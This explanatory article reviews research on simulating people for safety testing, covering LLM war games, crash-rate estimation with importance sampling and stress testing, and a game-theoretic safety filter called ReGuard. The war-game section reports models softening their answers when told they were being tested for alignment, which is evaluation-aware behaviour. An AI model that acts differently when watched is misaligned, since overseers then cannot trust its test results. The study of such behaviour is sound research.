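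They also argue that language models may make validation harder. If a rule-based crowd behaves oddly, a researcher can look for the rule responsible and change it. Nobody can trace a simulated student's choice of exit through a language model's parameters in that way. The choice may also differ between runs, or after the company updates the model, so another team would find it hard to repeat the study. Huxiu also quotes the pair's warning that a model's behaviour may become unstable in situations without historical precedent, which include many disasters.

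*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2026. Other papers have raised the same concern, including *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). A robustness audit checks whether a result holds after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as rewording a prompt.

Researchers have started to make the missing comparisons. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives the example of AgentSociety, a simulated society of more than 10,000 people, whose developers compare its results with social indicators and large surveys. The paper also describes pattern-oriented modelling, a method from older agent-based research that tests a simulation against several observed patterns at once. For the stadium, these might be the total exit time, the places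 where queues form, and the share of students who find their families before leaving. Errors that cancel out in one pattern will probably show up in another. But the paper agrees with Larooij and Törnberg that a language model's decision process is hidden, unlike a set of rules.

Li and colleagues argue instead that a simulation can be useful without being a forecast. One planner who saw simulated students all moving at the same speed asked about people who would need a ramp, a requirement that hadn't come up before. A faulty simulation can prompt such a question as well as an accurate one, so the critique matters little for this purpose. It matters much more for the 23% saving from the northwest exit, which is a forecast. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a scene that planners can check before moving on to ones they can't, but warn that growing trust may lead people to overlook a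 model's errors. The planners' trust came from a normal graduation, and it doesn't make the emergency results any more accurate.

Li and colleagues doubt that their approach would transfer easily to national security, where there is often no stable routine to check a simulation against.

### Experts and language models in the Taiwan Strait

In a war game, players act as leaders or their advisers and decide what their side does as a crisis unfolds. Governments use such games to test plans, but experts are expensive and hard to gather. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could stand in for the experts. They recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams.

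Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which small Chinese militia vessels gathered near an American aircraft carrier. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to choose a response. The teams had 21 possible actions to choose from across these two moves. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and descriptions of the players, and had each model write a whole team's discussion before choosing actions. They ran 80 games for each set-up.

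GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference in how often they chose an action wasn't statistically significant. This is a loose standard with only 48 human teams. If half the teams chose an action, the simulated share would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to count as significant.

The other differences between the models and the experts were mixed. On the first move, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon choose targets. Longer simulated discussions made the models' choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. But longer discussions also led the models to pick more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts.

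The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue their way to a decision. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". The players' backgrounds made no significant difference to what the team did, even when the researchers described everyone on it as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. A planner therefore couldn't use these simulations to learn how a more hawkish cabinet would act. All three models are now old, and the discussions improved between GPT-3.5 and the later two.

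### Newer attempts to simulate leaders

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in four exercises, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and made three choices per round from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

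Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results may be no better than guessing. Agreement fell between rounds partly because of the study's design, since the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The study also lacks a human benchmark, such as how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

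The models' explanations focused heavily on stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent. Experts noticed something similar when ChatGPT chose Russia's moves in a five-turn crisis game, which *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran the game in November 2025 for 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

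The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised much of the simulated Russia's behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. But the experts found it too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step, and it kept up steady pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes this partly to the model and partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Vladimir Putin makes decisions, so the caution may have come from the designers. The exercise tested only whether the moves looked Russian to experts, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting what Russia does.

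The experts and students in these studies were also role-playing, and nobody knows how closely a retired officer in a conference room resembles a president who might start a real war. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses historical records instead, comparing language models' moves in a Greenland crisis with what governments did in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. But the models were trained on text about those disputes. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that in their Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, no matter what had happened earlier in the game.

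### How models decide for themselves

Some of the best-known war games with language models test how the models themselves would behave in a crisis. This is important if governments use the models as advisers, but the results aren't predictions about how human leaders would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games with no human players. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports how often the models made nuclear threats. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne wrote that the models also used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all games. The models never chose any of the eight options for backing down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender.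 Without comparable human games, these figures can't show whether people would have done the same. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

The design of the game may matter as much as the model. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a few games in which two nuclear powers set their own goals, and both sides found ways to avoid war. When the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame the training data, which they describe as full of writing on deterrence and coercion.

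League and Dawson did too few runs to settle the question, and their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson propose keeping one model and one scenario fixed while varying the goals and the form of the moves.

A single sentence in the prompt can also change the result. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, each in the role of a national leader, how willing they were to start a war. The average answer was 20.7 out of 100. When Chupilkin began the prompt by telling each model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score dropped and the average fell to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Chupilkin was studying the models, not human leaders, but an analyst who uses one to simulate a leader has the same problem. If the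 prompt reveals that the crisis is a test, the simulated leader may become more peaceful for a reason that no real leader would share.

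## Can simulation find the rare actions that cause accidents?

Human drivers crash about once every million miles, as Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. A simulator that reproduced ordinary driving perfectly would therefore spend nearly all its time simulating trips without a crash.

### What 3,000 safe runs show

Suppose an analyst runs 3,000 independent simulations of a child following a chatbot's cooking advice, and none ends in a fire. If the chance of a fire in each run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

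(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one fire. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives this bound for any large test without failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure.

The bound holds only for people who behave like the simulated ones. If the simulated children always choose a glass bowl, the analyst can run 3 billion simulations without a fire. The bound will then shrink almost to zero, but the real danger will not change.

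Even with perfect simulated people, testing can take an impractical number of runs. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that an automated car is as safe as a human driver. A change to the car's software may mean starting again.

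### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The analyst makes dangerous behaviour more common in the test, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the simulator's probability for a behaviour x, and q(x) is the probability with which the test draws it, then

estimated risk = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of runs and fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

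Suppose the driver ahead of an automated car brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, and the automated car hits them in a fifth of those cases. The risk from hard braking is then 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the analyst has a 98% chance of seeing no crash.

The analyst could instead make the driver brake hard in half of the 1,000 runs, which would produce about 100 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimated risk is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

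The weights come from the simulator, though, so errors in its probabilities carry over into the risk estimate. If real drivers brake hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the simulator's probability is ten times too low. The real risk from hard braking is then 20 in 100,000, but the analyst will still report 2 in 100,000, however many runs the test includes. The estimates for other actions are unaffected. If drivers cutting in add a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the simulator has their frequency right, the estimated total is 3 in 100,000 and the true total is 21 in 100,000. If the simulator gives an action a probability of zero, the crashes it causes add nothing to the estimated risk, however many the test finds.

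Long trips create another difficulty because the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for every choice the analyst has altered. After many alterations, a few runs can have very large weights and dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues avoid this by changing the behaviour of selected vehicles only at moments when they could endanger the car being tested. The program draws the moves of all the other vehicles from frequencies recorded on Michigan highways. In a highway simulation, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with a test several orders of magnitude shorter.

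Once a second, each simulated driver either changed lane or picked one of 31 accelerations. The hardest braking available was 4 m/s², about half what a car can manage on a dry road. Reweighting can't recover the crashes that follow from an emergency stop, because the simulated drivers couldn't brake that hard.

Importance sampling also needs a good guess about where the failures are. In a car-following example from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), failures occupied a small region at the edge of the starting conditions that a model had classed as safe. When a program learned that region and sampled it more often, doubling the samples roughly halved the error. Ordinary sampling required about quadrupling the samples to do the same. In the paper's drone example, the learned region left out some of the failures.

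### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how common they are in total. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes how reinforcement learning can choose the simulated events x₁ … x_T so that the run ends in a failure and the product of their probabilities,

p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T),

is as large as possible. The result is the most likely route to an accident, whereas a worst-case game assumes the most damaging move that the rules allow, however improbable it is. Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype avoidance system. Another version compares two systems and looks for events that make only one of them fail, so a developer can check whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

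*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached likelier failures, more efficiently, than an older search technique. However, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find crashes no car could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. For example, a pedestrian who steps out a metre in front of the bumper will be hit every time, and engineers can't prevent that by changing the software. Corso and colleagues found a wider range of useful failures by building knowledge about driving into the search's reward.

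### Making simulated drivers dangerous

Other researchers train simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to imitate recorded drivers, so that its driving would stay natural, then used reinforcement learning to make it more dangerous to the car being tested. They report a 44% gain in efficiency over their baseline.

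*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes using crash records to steer a learned traffic model towards conflict. In 1,000 simulated runs of one-way traffic, the baseline had collision rates between 1.7% and 4.5%, and steering raised them substantially. Even the baseline rates are far higher than those on real roads, so neither set of figures measures how often people crash.

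Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* that attacking the tested car directly can make the other drivers unrealistic. Instead, they give a traffic model called ProSim a destination for another driver, and ProSim generates plausible driving towards it that reacts to the tested car. They only have to search over destinations, which is much easier than searching over every movement.

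In their test, an automated car on a highway tried to move into the right-hand lane while one simulated car drove nearby. After each run, the program recorded how close the two cars came. A method called Bayesian optimisation used these distances to pick the next goal, balancing areas it hadn't tried against areas that had already produced close calls. Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 simulations from each of three starting positions and compared them with 75 whose goals they spread across the same area without regard to danger:

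| Simulated car's starting position | Collisions without search | Collisions with search | Dangerous behaviour found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% | Brakes, and the tested car hits it from behind |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% | Brakes, and the tested car hits it from behind |
| Behind | 3% | 21% | Overtakes and merges into the right lane first |

The benefit is clearest in the first row, where trying 75 scattered goals would have found no collisions, while the search found about 12. All the failures came from the tested software's assumption that other cars would keep their lane and speed, an assumption an engineer could correct.

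The study tested one piece of driving software with one other car at a time, and it didn't compare the results with real crashes. It also assumed that drivers are dangerous only because the software has no information about where they are going. Mondelli and colleagues say that their method can't cover drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking. They add that traffic models are good at generating the most likely behaviour but poor at generating the unusual behaviour behind many accidents, and suggest combining these models with explicit models of human behaviour.

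### Describing a scenario in words

A language model can turn a written description, such as a child running out between parked cars, into a program for a driving simulator. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from a hazard analysis, the list of dangers that safety engineers draw up for a vehicle. Of 200 programs their model wrote, 94.2% had no syntax errors and 91.5% matched the description. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), language models act as student and teacher to generate tests that cause collisions.

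Chandra Shekar and Arab divided each of five settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's angle of approach, into five to nine values. They report 100% coverage because their scenarios, more than 1,000 in total, together used every value at least once. Nine well-chosen scenarios could also reach 100% by this measure. The values can be combined in 15,120 ways, and 1,000 different scenarios would cover about 7% of those combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab also tested 87% of the combinations they considered critical.

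A full score would still not account for behaviour that the five settings can't describe. In the paper's example program, a pedestrian crosses at a steady 1.5 metres per second, whereas a real child might stop halfway, see the car and run back.

### Simulated residents in a smart home

Software testers often use fuzzing, which means feeding a system random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used simulated residents to fuzz a smart home. The home was a computer model of one room with seven devices, including a heater, a window and a coffee machine. Every 30 simulated minutes, a program gave a language model the time, the temperature, the humidity and the state of the devices, and prompted it to choose the device settings. Every minute, the program checked ten safety and comfort rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioning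 together. The outdoor weather came from real records for 2018 to 2023.

The researchers used three small language models to simulate residents of a home, then compared the results with the same home running without a resident. The empty home rarely broke a rule, and only ever broke four of the ten. Simulated residents made violations of all ten more likely. They most often failed to keep the temperature and humidity within range or to shut the window when they went out.

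Li, Ban and colleagues see this as evidence that the models reproduce the unpredictability of human behaviour, but the violations could also be mistakes by the models. In the prompt, 1 meant "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, which is easy to mix up. One example answer the researchers gave the models listed the room temperature as 0°C in one line and 16°C in another. The residents were also supposed to be sensible, since the prompt's instructions were to make the room comfortable and consider security.

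The study didn't compare its results with the behaviour of real residents or with a program that switches devices at random. Such a program would probably break many of the same rules, so the results don't show that a language model is better than ordinary fuzzing. The open window is still worth fixing, because people do leave windows open when they go out. The designers could have the home close the window or send a reminder.

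### A simulated pilot

Goetz (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, proposed a similar way to test whether people can use safety-critical software. *Enhancing the Validation of Human Factors in User Interface Software Testing* describes a loop in which one program reads the text and buttons on a screen, a language model playing a pilot chooses the next action, and another program moves the mouse. The loop needs only a picture of the screen, so it works on software whose code the tester can't see. Goetz also added sudden jolts to the mouse movements to imitate using the software in a taxiing aircraft.

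Goetz tested a simulated pilot on a program that helps pilots plan quieter take-offs, and had 11 qualified pilots do the same three tasks in a flight simulator. The simulated pilot exposed four problems that the real pilots didn't find, but four of the real pilots found problems that it missed. The simulated and real pilots both found that some buttons were too small for a moving cockpit. The simulated pilot missed 12.7% of its 133 clicks, though this figure depends on how strongly Goetz chose to jolt the mouse.

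The workload measures matched less well. The simulated pilot's frustration score was 7.21 points above the real pilots' average of 1.45. Goetz calculated the simulated pilot's score from words in the program's log, so failed clicks counted as frustration whether or not they would have bothered a person. A single simulated pilot also can't show how much users differ. Goetz recommends the method as an early check before trials with people, not as a replacement for them.

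### From a hazard to a frequency

One plausible simulation run that ends in harm is enough to show that a hazard exists, but it can't show how often the hazard will occur, because analysts searching for danger deliberately distort how often the simulated people take particular actions.

*Research on the Physics–Intelligence Hybrid Theory Based Dynamic Scenario Library Generation* shows how large the distortion can be. A simulated car with automatic braking had an accident in about 5 of every 100 scenarios when the tests concentrated on critical ones. When the tests sampled the whole scenario library evenly, the rate was 4 in 10,000, about 125 times lower. Neither rate is an estimate of accidents on the road, because real traffic doesn't produce every scenario equally often.

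Yan and colleagues used crash records to try to get the frequencies right. They trained a model to imitate traffic recorded at an Ann Arbor roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Recorded traffic contains so few dangerous moments that a model trained on it produces far too many crashes. They therefore added a second network that corrects all but a small share of dangerous moves, and set that share so that the simulated crashes matched the real ones in frequency and type.

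The match in crash rates isn't independent evidence, because the researchers tuned the simulation to produce it. Their reports of realistic near misses and crash severity are more persuasive. Still, the crashes were between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. A new chatbot has no comparable accident records, so its developers can search for hazards long before they can estimate how often users will encounter them.

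### Are simulated people too calm?

A search can't find accidents that follow from panic, anger or recklessness if the simulated people never show them. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people approve of, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this to remove extreme behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a standard result for this kind of training. If π₀(x) is the pretrained model's probability for a reply x, r(x) is the reward for that reply, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point, then the ideal result of training is

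π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

If a panicky reply earns 2.3β less reward than a calm one, its probability relative to the calm reply falls by a factor of ten, because e²·³ is about 10. An analyst who used the trained model to estimate risk could make the same tenfold error as in the braking example.

Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 pretrained models and versions trained to be assistants predicted human behaviour, using 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The pretrained model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 comparisons. Telling the models to act as an emotional or selfish person barely changed this result.

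The assistants did better when there was no history to react to. They won most comparisons on one-off games and lotteries, and in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training suppresses behaviour such as retaliation, which people show after others have treated them badly. The results fit that conclusion, but the study didn't count acts of retaliation. It scored predictions of simple choices made by people who were in no danger.

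Role-play gives more direct evidence about unpleasant behaviour. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well they stayed in character. The average score was 3.21 for moral heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced a villain's deceit and manipulation with crude aggression. The biggest drop, between flawed people and egoists, may matter more for safety than the result for villains, because a driver who refuses to let anyone merge is selfish rather than evil. However, language models did the scoring, and fictional egoists may differ from real ones.

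Adding real examples to a prompt can make simulated social media users too hostile instead of too mild. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 users of X. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies. When it also included 30 of the user's posts, nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than those posts, and Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than the real users did.

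Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) also found that toxicity and emotional tone help to distinguish simulated replies from real ones. In their *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, pretrained models were harder to distinguish from people than versions trained to follow instructions. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models differed from people in how they resolved conflicts. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* warns that researchers may mistake cooperative dialogue produced by safety training for realistic behaviour.

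Further training can remove some of the restraint. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary models told to act paranoid kept inserting safety disclaimers into their answers, while models trained on paranoid choices answered directly. This result does not establish whether the trained models behaved like people with paranoia.

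An older alternative is to write emotions into the simulation as rules. *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations* (2026) compares two versions of a simulated fire. In one, people had no emotions and immediately knew about the fire and every exit. They all decided to leave right away, and nobody fell, panicked or trampled anyone. In the other, people had emotions and limited knowledge, and their decisions to leave were spread over about 80 time steps. The comparison shows that falls and trampling can disappear from a simulation when its people are calm and well informed, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from fear, because the two versions differ in both knowledge and emotion.

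None of these studies compares language models with people who were panicking or driving recklessly, so the evidence that models produce too little of this behaviour comes from milder examples. Simulated drivers also aren't always too careful. In the merging experiment, Gemini crashed nine times as often as people did, though there is no evidence that it crashed the way a reckless person would.

Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the dangerous action themselves, much as Mondelli and colleagues choose a driver's destination. An analyst could make Rosa run back into the building for her cat and see whether the evacuation plan still works. The model then only has to simulate what happens next, and the analyst can check records of real fires for how often people behave this way.

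## How can a system use simulated people to choose safe actions?

A running system will meet people and situations that nobody tested before its release. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore want the system to check each action before taking it, by predicting how the person might respond and rejecting any action that could leave the system unable to prevent harm. They describe this as a game between the AI and an imaginary human who always makes the worst plausible move.

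### The parts of the game

| Symbol | Meaning | In the microwave example |
|---|---|---|
| z | The AI's internal state, its record of the interaction so far | The chatbot's encoding of the conversation |
| a | The AI's action | A reply |
| h | The person's action | Heating food in a particular bowl |
| Â(z) | The predicted action set in state z | Using a glass bowl or a metal one |
| F | The failure set, the states in which the AI judges that harm may have happened | There is a fire |
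| ℓ(z) | The safety margin, which is negative inside F | +1 without a fire, −1 with one |

The chatbot can't see the state of the kitchen or of the child's mind, so it has to work from z. It updates z after every round using its own action, the child's action and anything else it observes.

The designer decides how pessimistic the set of predicted actions should be. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer could leave out reckless actions, such as a harmful act by someone who, as far as the AI can tell, understands the consequences.

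The paper lists four sources for the failure set. Designers can write rules, a language model can supply common-sense hazards, users can state needs such as an allergy, and the AI can infer needs that users never mention, such as avoiding a topic that upsets them.

The safe set contains every state from which the AI has a strategy for staying out of F forever, whatever the person does within the predicted action sets. The AI doesn't know whether it is talking to a careful child or a careless one, so the same strategy has to work for both, although the strategy can adapt to what the child does.

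### Working backwards from the fire

To find out whether a starting state z₀ is safe, Bajcsy and Fisac calculate its value:

V(z₀) = max over AI strategies, min over human strategies, of the smallest ℓ(zₜ) at any time t.

The AI tries to make the worst moment of the interaction as good as possible, and the virtual human tries to make it as bad as possible. V is the safety margin at that worst moment, and the state is safe if V is zero or more. If a conversation has nine harmless turns with a margin of +1 each and one turn that causes a fire, with a margin of −1, the margins add up to +8, but the conversation is unsafe because its smallest margin is −1.

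Nobody can list every possible conversation, so the method works one round at a time:

V(z) = maxₐ min_h min{ℓ(z), E[V(z′)]}, with h in Â(z).

Here z′ is the next state, and E is an average over what the AI might observe. A state's value is therefore the lower of its own margin and the value of what comes next.

Suppose a child asks how to make popcorn, and the chatbot can reply "Take a bowl" or "Take a microwave-safe bowl". In the next round, the child heats the popcorn. After the first reply, the predicted action set contains a glass bowl (+1) and a metal one (−1). The virtual child picks metal, so the first reply has a value of −1. If the set after the second reply contains only the glass bowl, that reply has a value of +1. The chatbot picks the reply with the higher value, so the starting state also has a value of +1. The starting state is safe only because the second reply is available.

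The answer depends on what the designer assumes about the child:

| What the child might do | Value of "Take a bowl" | Value of "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use metal unless told otherwise | −1 | +1 | Only the second reply is safe |
| Pick metal, but check with the chatbot before heating it and heed a warning | +1 | +1 | Either reply is safe, because the chatbot can warn the child later |
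| Use glass every time | +1 | +1 | Either reply looks safe |
| Use metal whatever the chatbot suggests | −1 | −1 | Neither reply is safe |

The third row is dangerous if real children sometimes use metal. The fourth row would stop the chatbot from helping any child make popcorn in a microwave, including those who would have followed its advice.

For realistic systems, Bajcsy and Fisac propose approximating the solution by training two neural networks against each other. One learns to keep the interaction safe, and the other learns to cause harm using only actions in the predicted set.

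### The three parts of a safety filter

An AI that cared only about winning this game would be safe but not much use, since a chatbot can avoid most kitchen accidents by refusing to discuss food. Bajcsy and Fisac instead let the ordinary AI choose its own actions and add a safety filter with three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid harm
- a safety monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still keep everyone safe after a proposed action
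- an intervention scheme, which allows the action if it passes the check and replaces it if it doesn't

In the highway car, the fallback is to brake and steer clear of the traffic ahead. Before the ordinary driving software accelerates the car, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time afterwards. If it could, the car accelerates; otherwise, the intervention scheme applies the brakes.

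Their theorem states that a filter of this kind keeps the AI out of its failure set for ever, however badly the ordinary AI behaves. This holds because the fallback works at the start, and the filter allows an action only if the fallback will still work after it. When a proposed action fails this check, the filter uses the fallback, which the monitor has already found to be safe.

The chain holds only if:

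- the monitor correctly judges the starting state to be safe
- the person's actions always stay within the predicted set
- the monitor is right about what the fallback can do

The fallback doesn't have to be good, but a poor one makes the filter intervene earlier and more often. If a chatbot's only fallback is to stop replying, it can't help a child who is already carrying a metal bowl to the microwave, so the filter would have to block the earlier, vague reply that sent the child to the cupboard.

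### Gaps in the guarantee

The theorem covers only harms that the AI can recognise, so the filter can keep the AI out of the states it classifies as failures and still let someone get hurt. If a child has a nut allergy and never mentions it, the chatbot can recommend a peanut snack and its margin can stay at +1 while the child has an allergic reaction. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and cannot detect its effect on the user.

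The value equation leaves another gap because it uses the virtual human's worst action but averages over what the AI might observe next. Suppose an action leads to a state worth +1 with 90% probability and to one worth −1 with 10% probability, depending on something outside the conversation. The average is +0.8, so a monitor that used this equation would allow an action that ends in harm one time in ten. To rule out such actions, the monitor would have to use the worst observation as well as the worst human action.

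Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that learned components will probably support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances do not rule out extremely unlikely disasters.

### The action that never comes up

A predicted action set sampled from a language model can leave out an action that the model could produce.

Suppose a simulated child uses a metal bowl 2% of the time. The chance that 100 independent samples all miss this is

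0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

The virtual human can't choose an action that isn't in the set, so in those cases the filter passes "Take a bowl" as safe. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 149 samples, and reducing it to 1% takes 228.

The filter is more likely to miss a dangerous response in a longer conversation. Suppose each of ten consecutive replies has a different dangerous response with a 2% probability. If the filter draws 100 new samples for each reply, it has only about a 24% chance of finding all ten dangerous responses.

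These figures use the simulated child's probabilities. If real children use metal 2% of the time but the simulated child does so 0.02% of the time, 100 samples will miss it 98% of the time. If the model never produces the action, no number of samples will reveal it.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same limit in question answering. If none of a model's sampled answers is acceptable, no rule for choosing among them can produce an acceptable one. The method therefore estimates the minimum risk for a given number of samples and doesn't guarantee a lower one. A chatbot's designer would need a similar estimate for human actions, and making it requires records of what people did.

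Prompting the model to look for problems would help. If an analyst asked for every way a child might misuse the advice, the model would probably mention the metal bowl immediately. But the list would also include actions that hardly anyone would take, and each one would be another possible trigger for the filter.

### ReGuard

Pandya, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues built a filter called ReGuard by training the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small language model. In their main test, ReGuard drove a simulated car past two obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The car moved at a constant speed, and every half-second the model chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The safety margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track, so ReGuard learned from crashes in the simulator rather than from labels on text.

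With each model doing all the steering, the results were:

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Small Llama trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Controller given the car's exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |

ReGuard came close to the controller with exact data and did far better than much larger models with no training on the task. It also did much better than the other small Llama. This comparison is more informative because ReGuard learned from what happened to the car, while the other Llama learned from another language model's assessment of each move.

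However, when the fallback would fail after a proposed move, the monitor detected this only 56% of the time. Missing the rest breaks one of the theorem's conditions, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard. They suggest that engineers could derive statistical guarantees after training.

ReGuard also supervised other language models as they drove, and led to more successful trips than a guardrail that could only stop the car. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it intervened. It had learned to check whether the next move would cause a crash, which is often too late, because a car can be a second from an obstacle with no way left to avoid it.

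In an online shopping test, ReGuard had to keep a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight baskets, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so some safety tasks may not need a purpose-built filter.

### Advising a simulated driver

Neither of those tests involved a simulated person. In a third test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters played the driver, and ReGuard could only give advice. It gave advice when its monitor classified the driver's intended move as dangerous. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and the other followed only urgent advice.

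| Simulated driver | Failures without advice | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard cut the first driver's failures by more than half but the second driver's by only about a sixth. Even the second driver was easy to model, because its prompt told it to do something other than what the adviser recommended unless the advice sounded very urgent, and ReGuard's own prompt explained this. A real passenger giving directions has to work out what will persuade the driver.

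ReGuard's prompt also contained the correct steering choice, which a separate controller had worked out from exact position data. The test measured whether ReGuard could time and phrase the advice, but not whether it could work out what to advise. Being given the answer seems to account for much of the benefit. When Pandya and colleagues let the adviser speak at every step, the untrained Llama model given the same answers failed 16.6% of the time with the ordinary driver, and ReGuard failed 15.1% of the time. Training made more difference with the driver who needed urgency, where the untrained model failed 56.7% of the time and ReGuard 46.5%.

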